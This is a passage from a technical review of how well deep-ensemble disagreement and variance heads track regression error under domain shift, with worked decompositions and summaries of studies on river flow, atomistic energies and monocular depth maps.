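Since e² in the equation cannot be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. Strong disagreement therefore proves that the members have large errors on average, but their mean may still be accurate. For example, two members that predict 9 and 11 metres for a surface at 10 metres disagree, but their mean is exactly right. Weak disagreement does not show whether the members are accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that strongly biased networks learn similar functions and so agree even on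 inputs outside the training set.

One experiment tested this with five small networks that learned a square wave from 200 random examples, each leaving out a different 40. Disagreement followed the error closely, though not perfectly. In a second experiment, repeatedly adding the training example on which the networks disagreed most gave clearly lower error than adding randomly chosen examples.

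### Shared error and individual error

The decomposition holds for any particular set of predictions. To see what to expect from an ensemble in general, write each member's prediction as the truth plus two kinds of error:

μₘ = y + b + δₘ

Here b is the error that all members share, and δₘ is the part of the error specific to member m. The δₘ are independent, with mean zero and variance d². One can think of b as the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many networks trained in the same way. The expected values are then as follows.

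| Quantity | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Squared error of one member | b² + d² |
| Squared error of the ensemble mean | b² + d²/M |
| Disagreement variance, dividing by M − 1 | d² |

Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels the shared error b, so disagreement does not depend on b. For the depth pixel, the disagreement variance is 0.10 when dividing by four. The individual parts therefore contribute only about 0.10/5 = 0.02 to the squared error of the mean. The remaining 8.98 or so is b², so a thousand more members would hardly reduce the error.

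Dividing the second row by the third gives the ratio of squared error to disagreement, b²/d² + 1/M. This ratio stays the same under a domain shift only if b² and d² rise by the same factor. A constant correction can allow for large shared errors as long as b²/d² does not change. The next table shows the effect on an ensemble of five when b²/d² does change. The growth ratios use disagreement alone as the uncertainty.

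| Situation | b (m) | d (m) | Root mean square error of the mean (m) | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 1 | 0.5 | 1.02 | – |
| Both parts triple | 3 | 1.5 | 3.07 | 1.00 |
| Only the shared error triples | 3 | 0.5 | 3.01 | 0.34 |
| Only the individual part triples | 1 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 2.55 |

Ensemble disagreement and the error of the ensemble mean plausibly both rise when the target inputs are new but the rule linking inputs to outputs is the same. In familiar regions, the training data keep the members' predictions similar and roughly correct. Farther away, the data don't determine the answer, so the members can diverge from each other and their mean can diverge from the truth. Disagreement and error don't necessarily rise by the same amount, because members with the same architecture may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

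A concept shift is less favourable. In the earlier example of a new lens, b jumps while d does not change. In other cases, d could even fall while b rises.

The theory in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) supports this distinction. It splits the expected error of a model made by averaging several networks' weights into bias, which corresponds to b², and variance, which corresponds to d². Bias dominates when the rule changes, and variance dominates when the inputs are new. But the formula for bias also contains a term for target inputs that the source data do not cover, so new inputs can raise the shared error too.

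*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) measured bias and variance for image classifiers on photographs with 15 kinds of added corruption, such as noise and blur. Both rose, but most of the additional error was bias, so d rose by less than the error did. Because the models were classifiers, this is only indirect evidence about dense regression.

### When the truth behaves like one more member

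Weather forecasters work with a condition under which disagreement has exactly the right size. Suppose the truth and the M members are all independent draws from one distribution with variance s². The error of the ensemble mean then has two sources. The truth lies away from the centre of the distribution, which contributes s², and the mean of M draws misses the centre slightly, which contributes s²/M. The sample variance of the members, dividing by M − 1, has an expected value of s². So

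expected squared error of the mean = (1 + 1/M) × expected sample variance

In this case b is the distance from the truth to the centre of the members' distribution, and it varies from one forecast to the next. The forecasters' condition amounts to b² and d² having the same average, s². Disagreement then needs no correction beyond the factor 1 + 1/M. For the depth pixel, the formula predicts a squared error of 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.12, or a typical error of 0.35 metres. The actual error of 3 metres is almost nine times as large.

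The factor depends on how the variance is calculated, and *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) sets out the corrections. Dividing by M instead of M − 1 in the variance changes the factor from (M + 1)/M to (M + 1)/(M − 1), which raises it from 1.2 to 1.5 for five members. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, derives the spread/skill ratio from the assumption that the true weather is indistinguishable from a member of an ideal ensemble.

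*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* shows why an ensemble can pass this test on average even if the assumption is false. Over many forecasts, the assumption requires the members to have the same mean as the truth, to have the same variance as the truth, and to covary with the truth as strongly as they covary with each other. The difference between spread and error combines violations of all three requirements, and these can cancel. In one simulated example, the members' variance over time was four times that of the truth, yet spread and error matched almost perfectly. Whenever the forecast was far from normal conditions, the members were too extreme, and the truth lay near the least extreme of them.

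### Why networks trained alike need not meet this condition

Whitaker and Loughe describe a perfect weather ensemble as one that samples all sources of forecast error correctly. A deep ensemble samples only two sources, the random starting weights and the random order of the training data. All members learn from the same images and reference values, with the same architecture and loss function, and receive the same input at test time. A fault in any of these contributes to b.

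Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, separate these omissions. One is the variation that a different training sample would have caused, and another is bias. They point out that a network flexible enough to represent the true function can still be biased, because the training data are finite and regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting them too closely, favours smoother functions.

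Each member's training loss depends only on that member's own errors, so nothing in training pushes the spread between members (d²) towards the error they share (b²). Adding members makes the estimate of d² more precise but doesn't bring d² closer to b². Training the members on different data or with different architectures would turn some of the shared error into disagreement, but the members would still share any error that those changes don't affect.

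River-flow forecasting shows how far a real ensemble can be from meeting the forecasters' condition. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) trained ten networks to predict daily flow in 269 river catchments in western Canada from temperature, rainfall and fixed features of the terrain. They trained on data from 1980 to 2005 and tested on data from 2013 to 2022. Their main measure was the standard deviation of the error divided by the disagreement, including the factor for ensemble size, so it equals 1 when the forecasters' condition holds.

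The ratio was above 1 in every catchment. It was 2.1 on the 10% of days with the lowest predicted flow and 4.3 on the 10% with the highest. On the 603 days when a river exceeded its highest flow in the training period, the ratio reached 17.9. Across the lowest 90% of predicted flows, the error grew roughly as the disagreement to the power 1.30. The error grew about two and a half times when the disagreement doubled, so multiplying the disagreement by a constant could not make it match the error.

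The ensemble nevertheless ranked the errors well. Removing the 20% of days with the most disagreement cut the root mean square error to 18% of its original value, compared with 8% for a perfect ranking. But removing the days with the highest predicted flow cut it to 22%, so the ranking worked mostly because errors are larger when rivers are high.

The networks' shared error accounts for only part of the gap. The measured flows are also uncertain, typically by 10% to 20% at high flows, and disagreement between the networks cannot include that uncertainty. Selecting days by their observed flow also favours days when the networks predicted too little, which affects the value of 17.9 but not the range from 2.1 to 4.3. Gallant and Wilson therefore put more weight on the growth of the ratio than on its absolute size, and argue that measurement error alone cannot account for such rapid growth.

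### Sampling noise in a small ensemble

Even an ensemble that met the forecasters' condition would give an imprecise variance map if it had only a few members. For independent Gaussian predictions, the sample variance has a relative standard deviation of √(2/(M − 1)). Taking the square root of a quantity roughly halves its relative error, so the sample standard deviation has a relative error of about

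1/√(2(M − 1))

For five members, this gives the 35% mentioned earlier. The last column of the table below shows the effect on a pixel where the true spread is 1 metre.

| Members | Relative error of the standard deviation | Measured spread in 95% of ensembles (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.35 to 1.67 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.68 to 1.31 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.80 to 1.20 |

In a map from five networks, two pixels with the same true spread can differ in measured disagreement by a factor of four or more. Averaging over many pixels reduces this noise less than it would if the noise were independent between pixels, because the same five networks produce every pixel. If one network deviates across a whole region, it raises the disagreement throughout that region.

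The noise lowers the correlation between disagreement and error, and it also makes the slope too shallow when squared error is plotted against disagreement variance. Many of the pixels with the highest measured disagreement have high values partly by chance, so their errors are smaller than the map suggests. Errors are likewise larger than the map suggests where measured disagreement is lowest. If the true variances have a standard deviation equal to their mean, a perfect ensemble of five gives a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, and a perfect ensemble of fifty gives about 0.92.

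This effect explains most of the shallow slopes that *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* found in operational forecasts several weeks ahead. In only about 15% of the area, the slopes differed significantly from those obtained when one ensemble member replaced the truth. A shallow slope from a small ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the ensemble responds too little to difficult cases.

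### What a variance head learns

A variance head can represent error that the ensemble members share, which disagreement cannot. It learns from its own member's squared errors, which include the shared error and have an expected value of b² + d² plus any noise in the reference values.

Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble with variance heads failed to follow the oscillations. Its disagreement stayed low there, but its predicted variance rose well above the true noise. They treat this as a defect because the predicted variance no longer measures noise alone, but it is useful to someone who only wants to know where the errors are.

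The advantage depends on the variance head having errors to learn from, and in the target domain the head can only extrapolate from the source. If fog makes every depth prediction wrong but the training data contained no fog, the head has not been trained to respond to fog.

Training errors can also be too small a guide on the source domain itself. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, adapts a classic statistical result to show by how much. Let y be a training value, μ the network's prediction for it, and y′ a fresh measurement at the same input. Then

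E[(y′ − μ)²] − E[(y − μ)²] = 2 Cov(y, μ)

The covariance is positive when the network has fitted the noise in its training values. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the network reproduces every training value exactly, the training error is 0, but the expected squared error on a fresh measurement at the same input is 2. With noise-free reference values, as in the car simulations, a fresh measurement would be identical to the first. The training error then understates the actual error only at new inputs, where the network has no training value to reproduce.

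The Gaussian loss worsens the problem by pushing the predicted variance toward zero as training errors shrink. The slope of the loss at one pixel with respect to the variance σ² is (σ² − e²)/(2σ⁴), where e is the error. When e is close to zero, the slope is approximately 1/(2σ²), which is positive, so each training step lowers the variance further, and the slope gets steeper as the variance shrinks. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained until their predictions stopped improving often had variances close to zero everywhere. The variances were often still ranked correctly, and one scaling factor fitted on held-out data from the same domain could restore their size.

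### The atomistic study

*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) tracked variance heads and disagreement through training and under two domain shifts. The networks predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. They output a single energy rather than a map, but they compute both the energy and its variance by summing contributions from the atoms. The reference energies come from calculations without random noise.

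The training data included 50,000 energies from density functional theory, an approximation that takes relatively little computation, and 5,000 from the more accurate coupled-cluster method. One group of ensembles trained only on the coupled-cluster energies. The other trained first on the density functional theory energies and then continued on the coupled-cluster ones (fine-tuning). Each ensemble had ten members with variance heads, and the whole procedure ran on five different splits of the data.

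For the first shift, the study held out 40% of the molecules completely. For the second, it ranked the arrangements of each molecule's atoms by energy, trained on the lower half and tested on those above the 55th percentile. Each test set had 5,000 arrangements.

The study measured calibration by sorting the test cases by predicted variance and dividing them into 15 equal groups. For each group, it divided the difference between the average variance and the average squared error by the average variance. The calibration error is the mean of these ratios. Zero means perfect calibration, and a value above one is possible only if the variances are too small. The table gives the results for total variance.

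| Test set | Spearman, accurate data only | Spearman, pretrained | Calibration error, accurate data only | Calibration error, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar molecules | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Unseen molecules | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Low energies, as in training | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| High energies | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 2.97 |

Neither ranking nor calibration got worse on unseen molecules. At high energies, ranking improved, but the calibration error rose about fourfold without pretraining and sevenfold with it. If the variances were too small by the same factor in all groups, a calibration error of 2.97 would mean that squared errors were about four times the predicted variance, or that errors were about twice the predicted standard deviation. The study's explanation for the better ranking is that high-energy errors are larger and easier to rank.

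These figures leave out 13 to 16 high-energy cases in each test set, in which the atoms were closer together than anywhere in the training data. The networks extrapolated so badly on these cases that a single one could dominate the average. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing methods, but it removes some of the cases where a warning would matter most.

Correcting the variances using familiar data made them worse at high energies. The study fitted a rising curve from predicted variance to squared error on the validation set. For the pretrained ensembles, this cut the calibration error on low energies from 0.43 to 0.15 but raised it on high energies from 2.97 to 8.11. The curve was flat beyond the largest variance in the validation set, so it could not assign high-energy cases a larger variance than any in that set.

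The training record shows that predicted variance was at fault, rather than disagreement. During fine-tuning, predicted variance fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error on held-out molecules, though it remained large enough on the training data. The calibration error of disagreement was comparatively stable. After 100 rounds of fine-tuning, predicted variance alone had a calibration error of about 80 on unseen molecules and 200 at high energies. The results in the table are much better because the study kept each network at its best validation score, which came after only one to three rounds.

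Uncertainty estimates with the wrong magnitude were still useful for choosing new training data, because this requires only a good ranking of cases. The study added 500 high-energy cases to the training set, picked either at random or by highest uncertainty. Compared with random picking, picking by uncertainty reduced the error on other high-energy cases by an additional 2.3 to 2.5 millielectronvolts per atom for the pretrained ensembles and 0.8 to 1.6 for the others. Before the cases were added, the errors were about 59 and 75 millielectronvolts per atom.

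### Why overconfidence must come from the heads

The study also derives an identity that separates the contributions of the two signals. Write A for the average predicted variance and D for the disagreement variance, so the total variance is A + D. By the ambiguity decomposition, the squared error of the ensemble mean is

e² = (1/M) Σₘ eₘ² − D

Subtracting this from the total variance gives

total variance − e² = [A − (1/M) Σₘ eₘ²] + 2D

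The bracket is the difference between the variances the heads predict and the squared errors of their own members, which they are trained to match. If every head matched its target, the bracket would be zero and the total variance would exceed the squared error of the mean by 2D, twice the disagreement. Total variance can be too small only where the heads underestimate the members' squared errors by more than 2D. The identity is also exact for averages over many cases, so it applies to the calibration errors above. The overconfidence at high energies therefore arose because the variance heads underestimated the members' squared errors.

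For the depth pixel, the heads predicted a variance of 0.25, while the members' squared errors averaged 9.08. The bracket is therefore 0.25 − 9.08 = −8.83. Adding 2D, which is 0.16, gives −8.67, which equals the total variance of 0.33 minus the squared error of 9.00. Correct heads would have predicted 9.08, giving a total variance of 9.16.

Under the identity, disagreement cannot include the error that all members share, so the variance heads have to predict it. After a domain shift, the heads have no errors from the new domain from which to learn the shared error's new size. An ensemble without variance heads, like those for the cars and the rivers, has no estimate of the shared error.

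The identity also explains why ensembles can be underconfident on familiar data. Averaging makes the prediction more accurate, but each member's variance head still estimates that member's larger error. Adding the disagreement increases the total variance further.

### Training problems of the Gaussian loss and their remedies

The Gaussian loss also affects the predictions themselves, because the gradient on each pixel's predicted mean is the pixel's error divided by its predicted variance. This reduces the influence of bad reference values, but it can also prevent a poor fit from improving. If the network fits a difficult region poorly at first, the predicted variance there rises and the region has less influence on training. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on atmospheric data, describes this as weaker pressure on the mean wherever noise dominates.

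A more basic problem is that the loss has no minimum if the network is flexible enough to fit the training values exactly, because the loss then keeps falling as the predicted variance shrinks towards zero. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) calls the objective ill-posed for this reason and studies regularisation as a remedy.

| Remedy | What it does | Drawback |
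|---|---|---|
| β-NLL | Multiplies each pixel's loss by σ²ᵝ. At β = 1, the pull on the mean no longer depends on the variance | β needs tuning |
| "Faithful" training | Trains the mean as with ordinary squared error and stops the variance head from changing the shared layers | The shared layers may discard information that the variance needs |
| Separate phases | Trains the mean first, then alternates between mean and variance | The length of the first phase needs tuning |
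| Regularisation or a prior on the variance | Keeps the variance from shrinking towards zero | Its strength needs tuning |
| Fitting on held-out errors | Trains the variance on data that the mean has not seen | Requires held-out data or repeated training |

Regier objects that methods such as β-NLL and faithful training still estimate the mean and the variance from the same examples, so the training errors remain too small. His alternative, cross-fitting, divides the data into ten parts, trains a network on nine, and records its errors on the tenth. It repeats this for each part, then fits the variance to the recorded errors. On three artificial problems, the average squared ratio of error to predicted standard deviation was as high as 1.51 with standard training. With cross-fitting, it stayed within a few per cent of the ideal value of 1 in all cases except one, where it was 1.15.

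Jordahn and colleagues instead left the trained network unchanged and added simple variance heads to its intermediate layers, fitting the heads on held-out data. On molecules, face photographs and two tables of numerical data, this usually matched or beat training the mean and variance together, although β-NLL did better on house prices. For one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough. They did not observe the poor mean fits that earlier papers had reported. They suspect that training in those papers stopped when the Gaussian loss was lowest on validation data, before the mean had finished improving.

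All these remedies use source data, including the held-out examples, so they correct the size of the variance only where errors resemble those on the source data. When Jordahn and colleagues tested their heads on molecules outside the training distribution, the heads performed only about as well as ordinary variance heads.

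## Do the signals find the errors in depth maps from unfamiliar scenes?

Estimating depth from a single photograph is a hard test for both signals because the errors come in two forms. A network may make local errors, such as giving some pixels at the edge of a chair the depth of the wall behind it. It can also make a scale error, where it gets every shape right but places the whole scene at, for instance, one and a half times its true distance. A scale error affects every pixel, yet the depth map still looks plausible. A photograph of a blank wall, for example, could show a wall 1 metre away or 5 metres away.

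*What the Averages Hide* splits the error into these two parts. Let dᵢ = ln pᵢ − ln gᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted depth at pixel i and gᵢ the true depth, and let μ be the average of dᵢ over the image. Then

(1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ² = μ² + (1/N) Σᵢ (dᵢ − μ)²

The term μ² is the scale error, and multiplying every predicted depth by e^(−μ) removes it. The other term is the error in structure, which includes errors at edges. Multiplying every depth by the same factor doesn't change it.

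This example shows how a shared scale error affects disagreement. An object stands 1 metre from the camera, and a wall stands 2 metres from it. At a pixel on the object's edge, three of five ensemble members predict the object's depth and two predict the wall's. In an unfamiliar scene with the same layout, all five members' predictions are 1.5 times as large.

| Pixel | Error, right scale (m) | Disagreement, right scale (m) | Error, 1.5 times too far (m) | Disagreement, 1.5 times too far (m) |
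|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the object | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Edge of the object | 0.40 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Wall | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.06 | 0.06 |

Disagreement ranks the three pixels perfectly by error in both scenes, so AUSE is zero in both. But the root mean square error has quadrupled while the average disagreement has grown only by a factor of 1.5, a growth ratio of 0.37. On the wall, the error is now about 18 times the disagreement. If the ensemble members had placed everything too close instead, their disagreement would have fallen.

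Ensemble disagreement can reveal a wrong scale only if the members predict different scales. A variance head can also detect the problem if its training data contain blank walls at many distances, because it can then learn that errors on such images tend to be large.

### Self-supervised depth on familiar roads

In *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020) compared ways of estimating uncertainty for networks that learn depth without reference values. Training uses the predicted depth to reconstruct one image from another view of the same scene, and the loss measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. With video from one camera, a network must also estimate how the camera moved. Doubling both the depths and the movement produces the same reconstruction, so training cannot determine the scale. With stereo image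 pairs, the known distance between the two lenses fixes the scale.

All training and test images came from KITTI driving scenes, so the experiment had no deliberate domain shift. The ensembles had eight members, each trained on a random quarter of the images, and dropout used eight passes. The table gives the area under the random gain for the root mean square error. This area is negative where removing pixels at random would have worked better.

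| Uncertainty signal | One camera (m) | Stereo pairs (m) | Both (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | −0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Dropout | 0.94 | −2.17 | −2.58 |
| Variance head trained on image mismatch | 0.92 | 2.40 | 1.56 |
| Variance head trained on another network's depths | 1.27 | 1.64 | 1.52 |

Ensemble disagreement was worse than chance at finding errors with one camera, but useful once stereo pairs had fixed the scale. Poggi and colleagues suspect that the unknown scale caused the poor result, which is plausible because the members can differ in scale and so disagree for reasons unrelated to their errors. With one camera, even the difference between the predictions for an image and its mirror image did better than the ensemble, with a gain of 0.41 metres.

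Dropout showed the reverse pattern, but the dropout networks trained on stereo pairs also predicted depth less accurately, with a root mean square error of 4.9 metres compared with 3.9 for the ordinary network. Their poor uncertainty estimates may therefore come more from a poor fit than from the known scale.

The variance heads did well in every setting. With one camera, the better version came from training a second network to copy the first network's depth maps. This training doesn't depend on the camera's estimated movement, so the head has to account only for errors in depth. Combining this head with an ensemble raised the gain only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.32 metres.

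These results do not show whether any signal detects a wrong scale. Poggi and colleagues rescaled the single-camera predictions before scoring them, as researchers usually do for self-supervised networks, so an error in overall scale did not count. They also measured only ranking within each image.

### Depth completion from synthetic to real streets

Also in 2020, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön tested ensembles and dropout under a real domain shift in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*. Their task was depth completion, in which a network receives a photograph and a few laser depth measurements and fills in the depth of the remaining pixels. They trained the networks only on Virtual KITTI, which has 18,930 training examples of computer-generated driving scenes, and tested them on 1,000 real images from KITTI.

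Ilg and colleagues had earlier compared ensembles with dropout, using eight predictions for each. Gustafsson and colleagues varied the number of predictions from 1 to 32, always using the same number for both methods. All their networks had variance heads, so they measured uncertainty as the total variance. They repeated each experiment several times to see how much the results varied.

Ranking improved for both methods as the number of predictions grew, and the ensembles had the lower AUSE throughout. The methods differed more clearly in calibration. Gustafsson and colleagues built prediction intervals at 100 confidence levels and averaged the gap between intended and actual coverage. Adding ensemble members reduced this gap, but adding dropout passes increased it. They used a dropout rate of 50% and acknowledge that careful tuning might remove the difference between the methods on a particular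 task.

These comparisons started from a single network with a variance head, so the improvement from adding members shows that disagreement helped after the shift. An artificial problem in the same paper suggests why. A network with a variance head learned a noisy sine curve from 1,000 points between −3 and 3. Its predicted variance closely matched the noise within that range, but the network was overconfident outside it. Averaging over many plausible networks gave more reasonable uncertainties there.

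This is direct evidence about calibration under a shift, but on an easier problem than estimating depth from a photograph alone. About 4% of the pixels in the KITTI input had a laser measurement of distance, so the network was much less likely to get the scale of the whole depth map wrong. The AUSE also pooled pixels from all the test images, so part of it reflects differences between scenes.

### Depth Anything V2 with five kinds of uncertainty

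Newer depth models start from a large pretrained network. Landgraf and colleagues fine-tuned Depth Anything V2 separately on four datasets and compared five kinds of uncertainty estimate. They left out full deep ensembles because giving each member random starting weights would discard the pretraining. Instead, they attached ten output heads to one shared encoder, the part of the network that turns the image into features. Each head can convert those features to depth differently, but any fault in the features affects all ten.

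The other methods were a variance head, ten dropout passes, a learned confidence map like VGGT's, and flipping, which compares the predictions for an image with those for its horizontal and vertical mirror images. The table gives Spearman's correlation between uncertainty and absolute error for the medium-sized version of the model.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Variance head | Dropout | Ten heads | Flipping |
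|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 (rooms) | 795 real | 654 real | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 2,975 real | 500 real | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| UseGeo (aerial) | 551 real | 277 real | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| HOPE (household objects) | 49,450 synthetic | 457 real | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Only HOPE involves a clear domain shift between fine-tuning and testing. In each of the other datasets, the fine-tuning and test images come from the same collection. On HOPE, the variance head had the highest correlation and the lowest AUSE at all three model sizes. Its AUSE was between 0.12 and 0.14, while every other method scored 0.17 or higher.

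The variance head's correlation is almost the same on HOPE as on NYUv2, although depth errors were much larger on HOPE. Without any uncertainty method, the medium-sized model had an average relative error of 23% on HOPE and 8% on NYUv2. The two datasets show different scenes, so the similar correlations do not establish that the shift left the ranking intact. That would require a test on synthetic HOPE images, which the study did not include.

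The learned confidence map had a correlation with error of −0.28 on HOPE and 0.36 on Cityscapes. The sign is hard to interpret because the loss rewards high confidence where errors are small, but Landgraf and colleagues describe the confidence as an uncertainty. If it is read as confidence, the map may be working on HOPE and failing on Cityscapes.

High correlations on Cityscapes also need careful interpretation, because errors in street scenes tend to grow with distance and the variance head gave high uncertainty to distant regions. A scale error would strengthen this relation. If every predicted depth is 25% too large, each pixel's error is a quarter of its true depth, and any uncertainty that rises steadily with distance ranks the pixels perfectly by error. The medium-sized model without an uncertainty method placed only 60% of Cityscapes pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, but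 97% within a factor of 1.56. Moderate scale errors across whole images would produce this pattern, but Landgraf and colleagues did not separate errors in scale from errors in structure.

On the aerial images, none of the methods ranked errors well at any model size, even without a shift. The highest correlation was 0.13. Landgraf and colleagues attribute the variance head's poor result to large depth values, which inflate its loss. That cannot explain the other methods' poor results, because they did not use this loss. Most pixels in an aerial image lie at fairly similar distances, so the uncertainties may vary too little to allow a high correlation.

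Landgraf and colleagues also called a pixel "uncertain" if its uncertainty was above the median of its own image. Tripling every uncertainty in an image would leave the same pixels uncertain, so these scores cannot show whether uncertainty rises across a whole image. With the variance head on HOPE, 62% of inaccurate pixels were uncertain, against 50% expected by chance. But the reported accuracy was 50% for the certain pixels and 62% for all pixels. Because the median puts half the pixels on each side, these three figures cannot describe the same set of pixels, so the rank-based measures are safer to rely on here.

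None of these measures tests calibration, although the study uses that word for ranking.

### How much of the error is scale?

Later depth models predict metric depth on unfamiliar datasets without fine-tuning. *What the Averages Hide*, published in November 2026, tested 11 recent architectures on 4,406 real images from seven datasets of everyday scenes. Six of the architectures have none of these datasets in their listed training data, and the other five were trained on one of them. The paper evaluated seven architectures both with and without the camera's true focal length and the other four only with it, for a total of 18 evaluations.

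The study counts an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels are within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Even in the best evaluation, 7.7% of images were failures. The 18 evaluations had 15,085 failures in total, and multiplying each depth map by a single factor computed from the true depths eliminated 98.3% of them. In 78.8% of failures the structure was intact, meaning that at least 90% of pixels came within a factor of 1.25 after this correction.

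The threshold favours scale as an explanation, because a scale error above 25% can fail an entire image, while a structural error must cover half the image to do so. Under the logarithmic formula, which uses no threshold, scale still accounted for 93% of the mean squared log error on failed images and 80% on all images. The main exception was DDAD, a driving dataset, where only 52% of failures had intact structure.

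A constant correction for each dataset would usually not fix the scale error, because the error changes from image to image. The part that was constant within a dataset made up a median of 14% of the mean squared scale error across the combinations of evaluation and dataset. A warning for individual images would therefore be useful.

### Do different models fail on the same images?

If different architectures make the same scale errors, members of one ensemble will probably share them too, since they have even more in common. *What the Averages Hide* compared the 11 architectures, all with the true focal length. The 387 images on which at least six of them failed were 8.8% of the total but accounted for 42% of all failures. On these images, an average of 92% of the failing architectures erred in the same direction.

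Nearly all of the 387 images came from two datasets. On HAMMER, which shows objects on tables, 99.5% of the failing predictions placed the scene too far away. On DIODE, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, only 55% did, and the direction of the error varied with the scene. Ninety per cent of the shared failures came from nine recorded scenes, so their exact share depends heavily on which scenes the datasets contain. Hard scenes do not fully explain the shared failures, because failures of different architectures were also correlated within a scene, at about 0.23 on average on both datasets. Shuffling each architecture's failures among the images of that scene reduced this correlation to zero.

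Paired recordings on HAMMER point to missing size cues as a cause of the failures. A robot arm moved a camera along the same path twice, once with objects on the table and once without. The architectures failed on an average of 49% of the images of the empty table and 30% of the matching images with objects. Adding objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 architectures. The improvement was almost the same when the study measured scale only on the background, so the objects helped the models judge the distance of the whole scene.

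More visual detail does not always help. The study also used recordings of flat and zigzag boards, some of them covered with posters or other prints. On the four recordings with prints, all 11 architectures placed the scene too close, typically by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3, although they predicted its structure almost perfectly. In an ordinary office filmed with the same camera, their average predictions ranged from about 11% too close to 2% too far, so the camera did not cause the error.

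Across 11 architectures and these eight board recordings, 84% of the variation in average log scale error came from differences between recordings that all architectures shared. The remaining 16% came from differences between architectures. If we treat the 11 architectures as an ensemble, a rough calculation puts their shared scale error at no less than √(84/16), or 2.3, times their disagreement about scale. This ratio does not apply to everyday photographs in general, because the recordings deliberately contain little besides boards.

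The 11 architectures also have much in common. Ten use encoders from the DINO family of pretrained networks, and four share the code that converts the encoder's output into depth. When the study grouped the architectures into six families and counted a failure as shared only if four families failed, 206 of HAMMER's 218 shared failures remained, but only 95 of DIODE's 157 did.

One architecture, MetricAnything-DepthMap, succeeded on 154 of the 165 HAMMER images that at least nine architectures failed on. It tended to place HAMMER scenes too close, which happened to compensate on images where the others placed them too far away, so its success does not show that it had found the right cues. In a mixed ensemble, its different bias would have increased disagreement on those images.

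### Can a map be right at edges and still miss a wrong scale?

The numerical example shows that this is possible, and the results from everyday scenes make it likely for ensemble disagreement. Most of the error in recent models is in scale, and different architectures often get the scale wrong in the same direction. But *What the Averages Hide* compares predictions rather than uncertainty maps, so an ensemble might still disagree more about scale on its worst images, even if it disagrees too little.

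In examples chosen by Landgraf and colleagues, the signals find some errors and miss others. In a room from NYUv2, the variance head gave high uncertainty to object boundaries and two open doors. In another room, flipping missed a large error on the back of a chair in the foreground. On HOPE, the model got the absolute depth of a large object wrong, and the learned confidence map marked the entire object as uncertain. This suggests that uncertainty maps can detect more than edges, but it is one hand-picked image of an object that stands out from its surroundings. It does not show that the map would respond if the whole scene had the wrong scale.

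The four studies each measure part of what a complete test would need.

| Study | Domain shift | Uncertainty measured | Can the result show a missed scale error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poggi and colleagues | None, KITTI throughout | Ranking | No, ranking is within each image |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | Synthetic to real | Ranking and calibration | Barely, since the input contains laser depths |
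| Landgraf and colleagues | Synthetic to real on HOPE only | Ranking | No, scale and structure are not separate |
| *What the Averages Hide* | Mostly datasets absent from training | None | No, but it measures the scale error itself |

None of them compares an image's overall uncertainty with its scale error. For an ensemble, one could average each member's predicted log depth over the image, measure disagreement about scale by the spread of these averages, and check across many images whether the spread rises with the size of μ. A variance map alone is not enough, because it does not show how errors at different pixels combine. For a variance head, one could compare the average predicted relative error with the actual scale error. Either test would need both familiar and unfamiliar images to give a growth ratio.

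## Do they hold on medical and satellite images from new places?

The depth studies mostly measured how well uncertainty ranks errors within an image, but the broadest test on medical and satellite images measured coverage. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) took intervals that cover 90% of the true values on familiar images and checked how many they cover on images from other hospitals, other countries or a wider range of cases.

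### Twelve datasets with one number per image

Each dataset pairs images of 64 by 64 pixels with a single number to predict, such as the number of cells in a microscope image. Two synthetic datasets have no domain shift and serve as baselines. Four more are versions of these in which the training data lack part of the range of answers. The remaining six use real images, four of them medical.

Five of the ten methods give an interval for every image. They are a single network with a variance head, an ensemble of five networks without variance heads, an ensemble of five with them (the "Gaussian ensemble"), a network that predicts the 5th and 95th percentiles directly, and conformal prediction, which gives every image an interval of the same width based on errors on held-out data. The other five add a rule for when to give no prediction.

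Before testing, Gustafsson and colleagues moved both ends of each method's intervals by a constant, so that the intervals contained the true value for exactly 90% of held-out source images. Coverage far below 90% on the test images therefore comes from the change of data.

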